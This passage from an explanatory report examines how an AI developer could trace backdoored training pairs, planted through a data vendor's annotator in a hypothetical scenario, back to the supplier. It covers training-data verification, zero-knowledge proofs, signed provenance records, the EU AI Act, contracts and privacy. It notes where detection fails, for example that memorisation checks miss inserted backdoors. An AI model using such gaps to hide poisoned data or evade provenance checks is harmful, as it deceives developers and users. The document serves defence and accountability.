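| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

The method helped a lot when the attack had ruined the classifier and hardly at all when the damage was mild. In one case it did worse than no defence, presumably because it excluded honest devices. It also needed enough trusted data. In another test, it needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and its detection was close to perfect with 280.

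Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to make the model less accurate overall, but a backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged, as it did in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. If Alder retrained without Brook's delivery, it would lose 49,900 good pairs along with the 100 bad ones. The assistant would probably do slightly worse on ordinary tests, which would make Brook look like a valuable supplier under this method.

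The method allows Alder to measure something other than accuracy. But to measure how often the Lindqvist guideline produces unsafe code, Alder must already know about the guideline. The measurement is then an ordinary removal test, which can clear both Brook and Dunn if each delivered enough poison. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

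### Proving which data a model was trained on

A perfect archive of deliveries is weak evidence if Alder can't show that it trained the model on those files. Brook might claim that the 100 pairs came from somewhere else and that Alder added them to the archive later.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied a version of this problem in which a developer has to convince an outside verifier of what data a model was trained on. The developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the entire training run would take the verifier far too much computation, so the researchers looked for checks that needed less.

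One check ties the training run to the exact dataset. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. The developer must calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining the hashes end to end, and r is a short random number that the developer picks. Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the order of all the data. If Alder added incriminating pairs to the archive after training, the altered archive would produce an order that didn't match the checkpoints.

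To test the match, the verifier uses the fact that a model remembers recent examples best. The memorisation of example d at checkpoint W is

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0. If the loss on one training document is 3.0 before the model trains on it and 2.8 just after, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, average memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the data, then slowly declined. Fake checkpoints didn't show this pattern. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data, which adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

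The method is much weaker against data that the developer never declared, because the verifier can't test the memorisation of text it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 in 18 segments and secretly added data to one of them, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation test didn't detect either addition. The weights did change by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the problem. But they write that their method can't yet catch small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

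A more basic limit for Alder is that the checks are meant to catch a developer who lies about its data. Alder would truthfully declare all 500,000 pairs, including Cole's, so the proof would succeed even though the backdoor was still there. The proof would still make the archive harder for Brook to dispute, and an outside investigator wouldn't have to take Alder's word for what it contained.

The verifier in this scheme sees the data, which suppliers and developers may not accept. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines three requirements for such a proof of training: an honest developer can always produce one, nobody can produce one without a dataset that yields the model, and the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond a sealed commitment to each. *ZKBoost* provides such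 a proof for XGBoost, which builds models out of decision trees and is far simpler than a language model.

*ZKPROV* (2025) explains that proving the full training process generally takes too much computation for large language models. Instead, it proves that a model is linked to a specific authenticated dataset, without checking how the training was done. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties training proofs to provenance records and to rules about which data a developer may use. An authenticated dataset can still contain poison, so Brook's delivery would pass these checks too.

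Special hardware can also be used to produce provenance records. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that runs each stage of training inside a protected part of the processor, which can certify what program it ran. The system signs a record of each stage's inputs and outputs. The paper cites earlier work in which such protection slowed the fine-tuning of models like Llama 2 by less than 10%. Its own case studies cover the fine-tuning of two small models, so they don't show how the record-keeping would work for a frontier model with thousands of sources. The design also assumes that the service issuing the records is honest.

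### Would current standards name a supplier?

The tools for signing finished models are further along than those for training data. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but such a signature shows only who released a model. The paper also cites a draft internet standard for records running from training data to a model's output.

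The agencies also want developers to demand an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components. If it listed every dataset and its seller, Alder's customers could learn from it that Brook exists, which they cannot learn from the public summaries. It would still not connect Brook to any particular pair. NCSC-NZ and its partners say that tracking all changes to a dataset since its creation is still under development.

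C2PA, a standard that began with photographs and journalism, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a media file. Spoczynski and colleagues consider it attractive for datasets because its format is easy to extend. The record can also survive some edits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VerITAS, a system that proves a signed image was only cropped or resized. Text has no obvious equivalent, because a paraphrase can change every word while keeping the meaning, and a proof that allowed any paraphrase would also allow a lot of poison. If Brook signed each pair using C2PA, the records would identify Brook as the source, but a simple signed list would do the same.

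The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. These descriptions cover the dataset as a whole. They would help Alder find out whether Brook had bought its data from someone else, if Brook described the data truthfully.

Even licence labels, which are simpler than provenance records, are often missing or wrong on public datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research project, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and it reported error rates above 50%. Alder's invoices are probably more accurate, because a company has better reasons to record whom it paid than a volunteer has to record a licence. The audit mainly raises concerns about public datasets and about vendors that build products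 from them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, provides a common vocabulary for attacks. The supply chain guidance already uses the report's codes to classify kinds of poisoning. This helps developers compare incidents, but the codes don't identify who carried them out.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, with a later deadline for older models. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the provenance of their data, and the EU's AI Office can request it. A regulator could learn from this documentation that Alder bought data from Brook, but the Act does not require developers to label every example with its source.

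The Act's explicit provision on data poisoning applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. Providers of these systems must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, but the provision does not specifically require supplier labels. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it.

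None of these standards and laws would be enough to identify Brook unless Alder had also kept its own labels. ETSI's standard comes closest for scraped data, because an address and a time identify the website, though not the person who wrote a comment on it. For purchased data, Alder needs a supplier number on every example, the original delivery and Brook's signature, and it can start keeping these records without any change in the law.

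### Contracts, deletion and privacy

A contract can give the buyer access to records that only Brook holds. The agencies advise buyers to require a formal certificate that data is free from *known* compromised material. Brook could honestly sign this and still deliver Cole's pairs, because it doesn't know about them. Promises about what Brook does are easier to check. Brook could promise to verify its workers' identities, disclose any data it bought from others, hash each worker's files on the day of submission, and report break-ins within a fixed number of days.

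Alder also needs the right to inspect Brook's task logs after an incident. Brook will resist giving a customer unrestricted access, since the logs may reveal other customers' projects. A reasonable compromise would be a neutral auditor who may answer only specific questions, such as who wrote these 100 pairs and what else that person submitted.

How long Brook keeps its logs matters as much as access to them. Suppose Brook delivers the pairs in January, Alder releases the assistant in September, and the first complaint arrives the following April. If Brook deletes its logs after 12 months, the link between the worker code and Cole is lost three months before the complaint. The contract should base the retention period on the expected life of the model rather than the length of the project, and should say what happens to the logs if Brook closes.

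Keeping every record conflicts with duties to delete data. European data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and gives people a right to request deletion in some circumstances. An exception covers data needed for legal claims, but it probably would not justify keeping every worker's records indefinitely in case one worker turns out to be a saboteur. Security guidance contains the same tension. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database "where feasible" and acknowledge that developers may need to delete old material. ETSI requires developers to keep an audit trail for datasets, but also to delete the relevant data securely when they retire a model.

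One way to reconcile these duties is to keep the data outside the permanent log and store only hashes in the log. Alder can then delete a pair without breaking the log. A plain hash of a worker's name isn't safe, because anyone with a list of likely names can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this, and deleting the number later leaves no way to match the hash to a name. But whatever Alder deletes for privacy is also lost as evidence. Once the text of Cole's pairs is gone, the log still shows that Brook delivered something on a certain day, but not what it was.

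Worker codes normally protect annotators' privacy, since Alder can set aside everything under Cole's code without knowing his name. They also protect Cole if he works for both Brook and Dunn, because the two firms give him different codes and neither customer nor vendor can see that both belong to one person. A shared register of identities would reveal the link, but it could also become an industry blacklist, and a worker wrongly accused because of a faulty trace might lose every employer at once. It would be safer for an independent party to hold the names and compare them across firms only after a human reviewer had confirmed the poisoned pairs.
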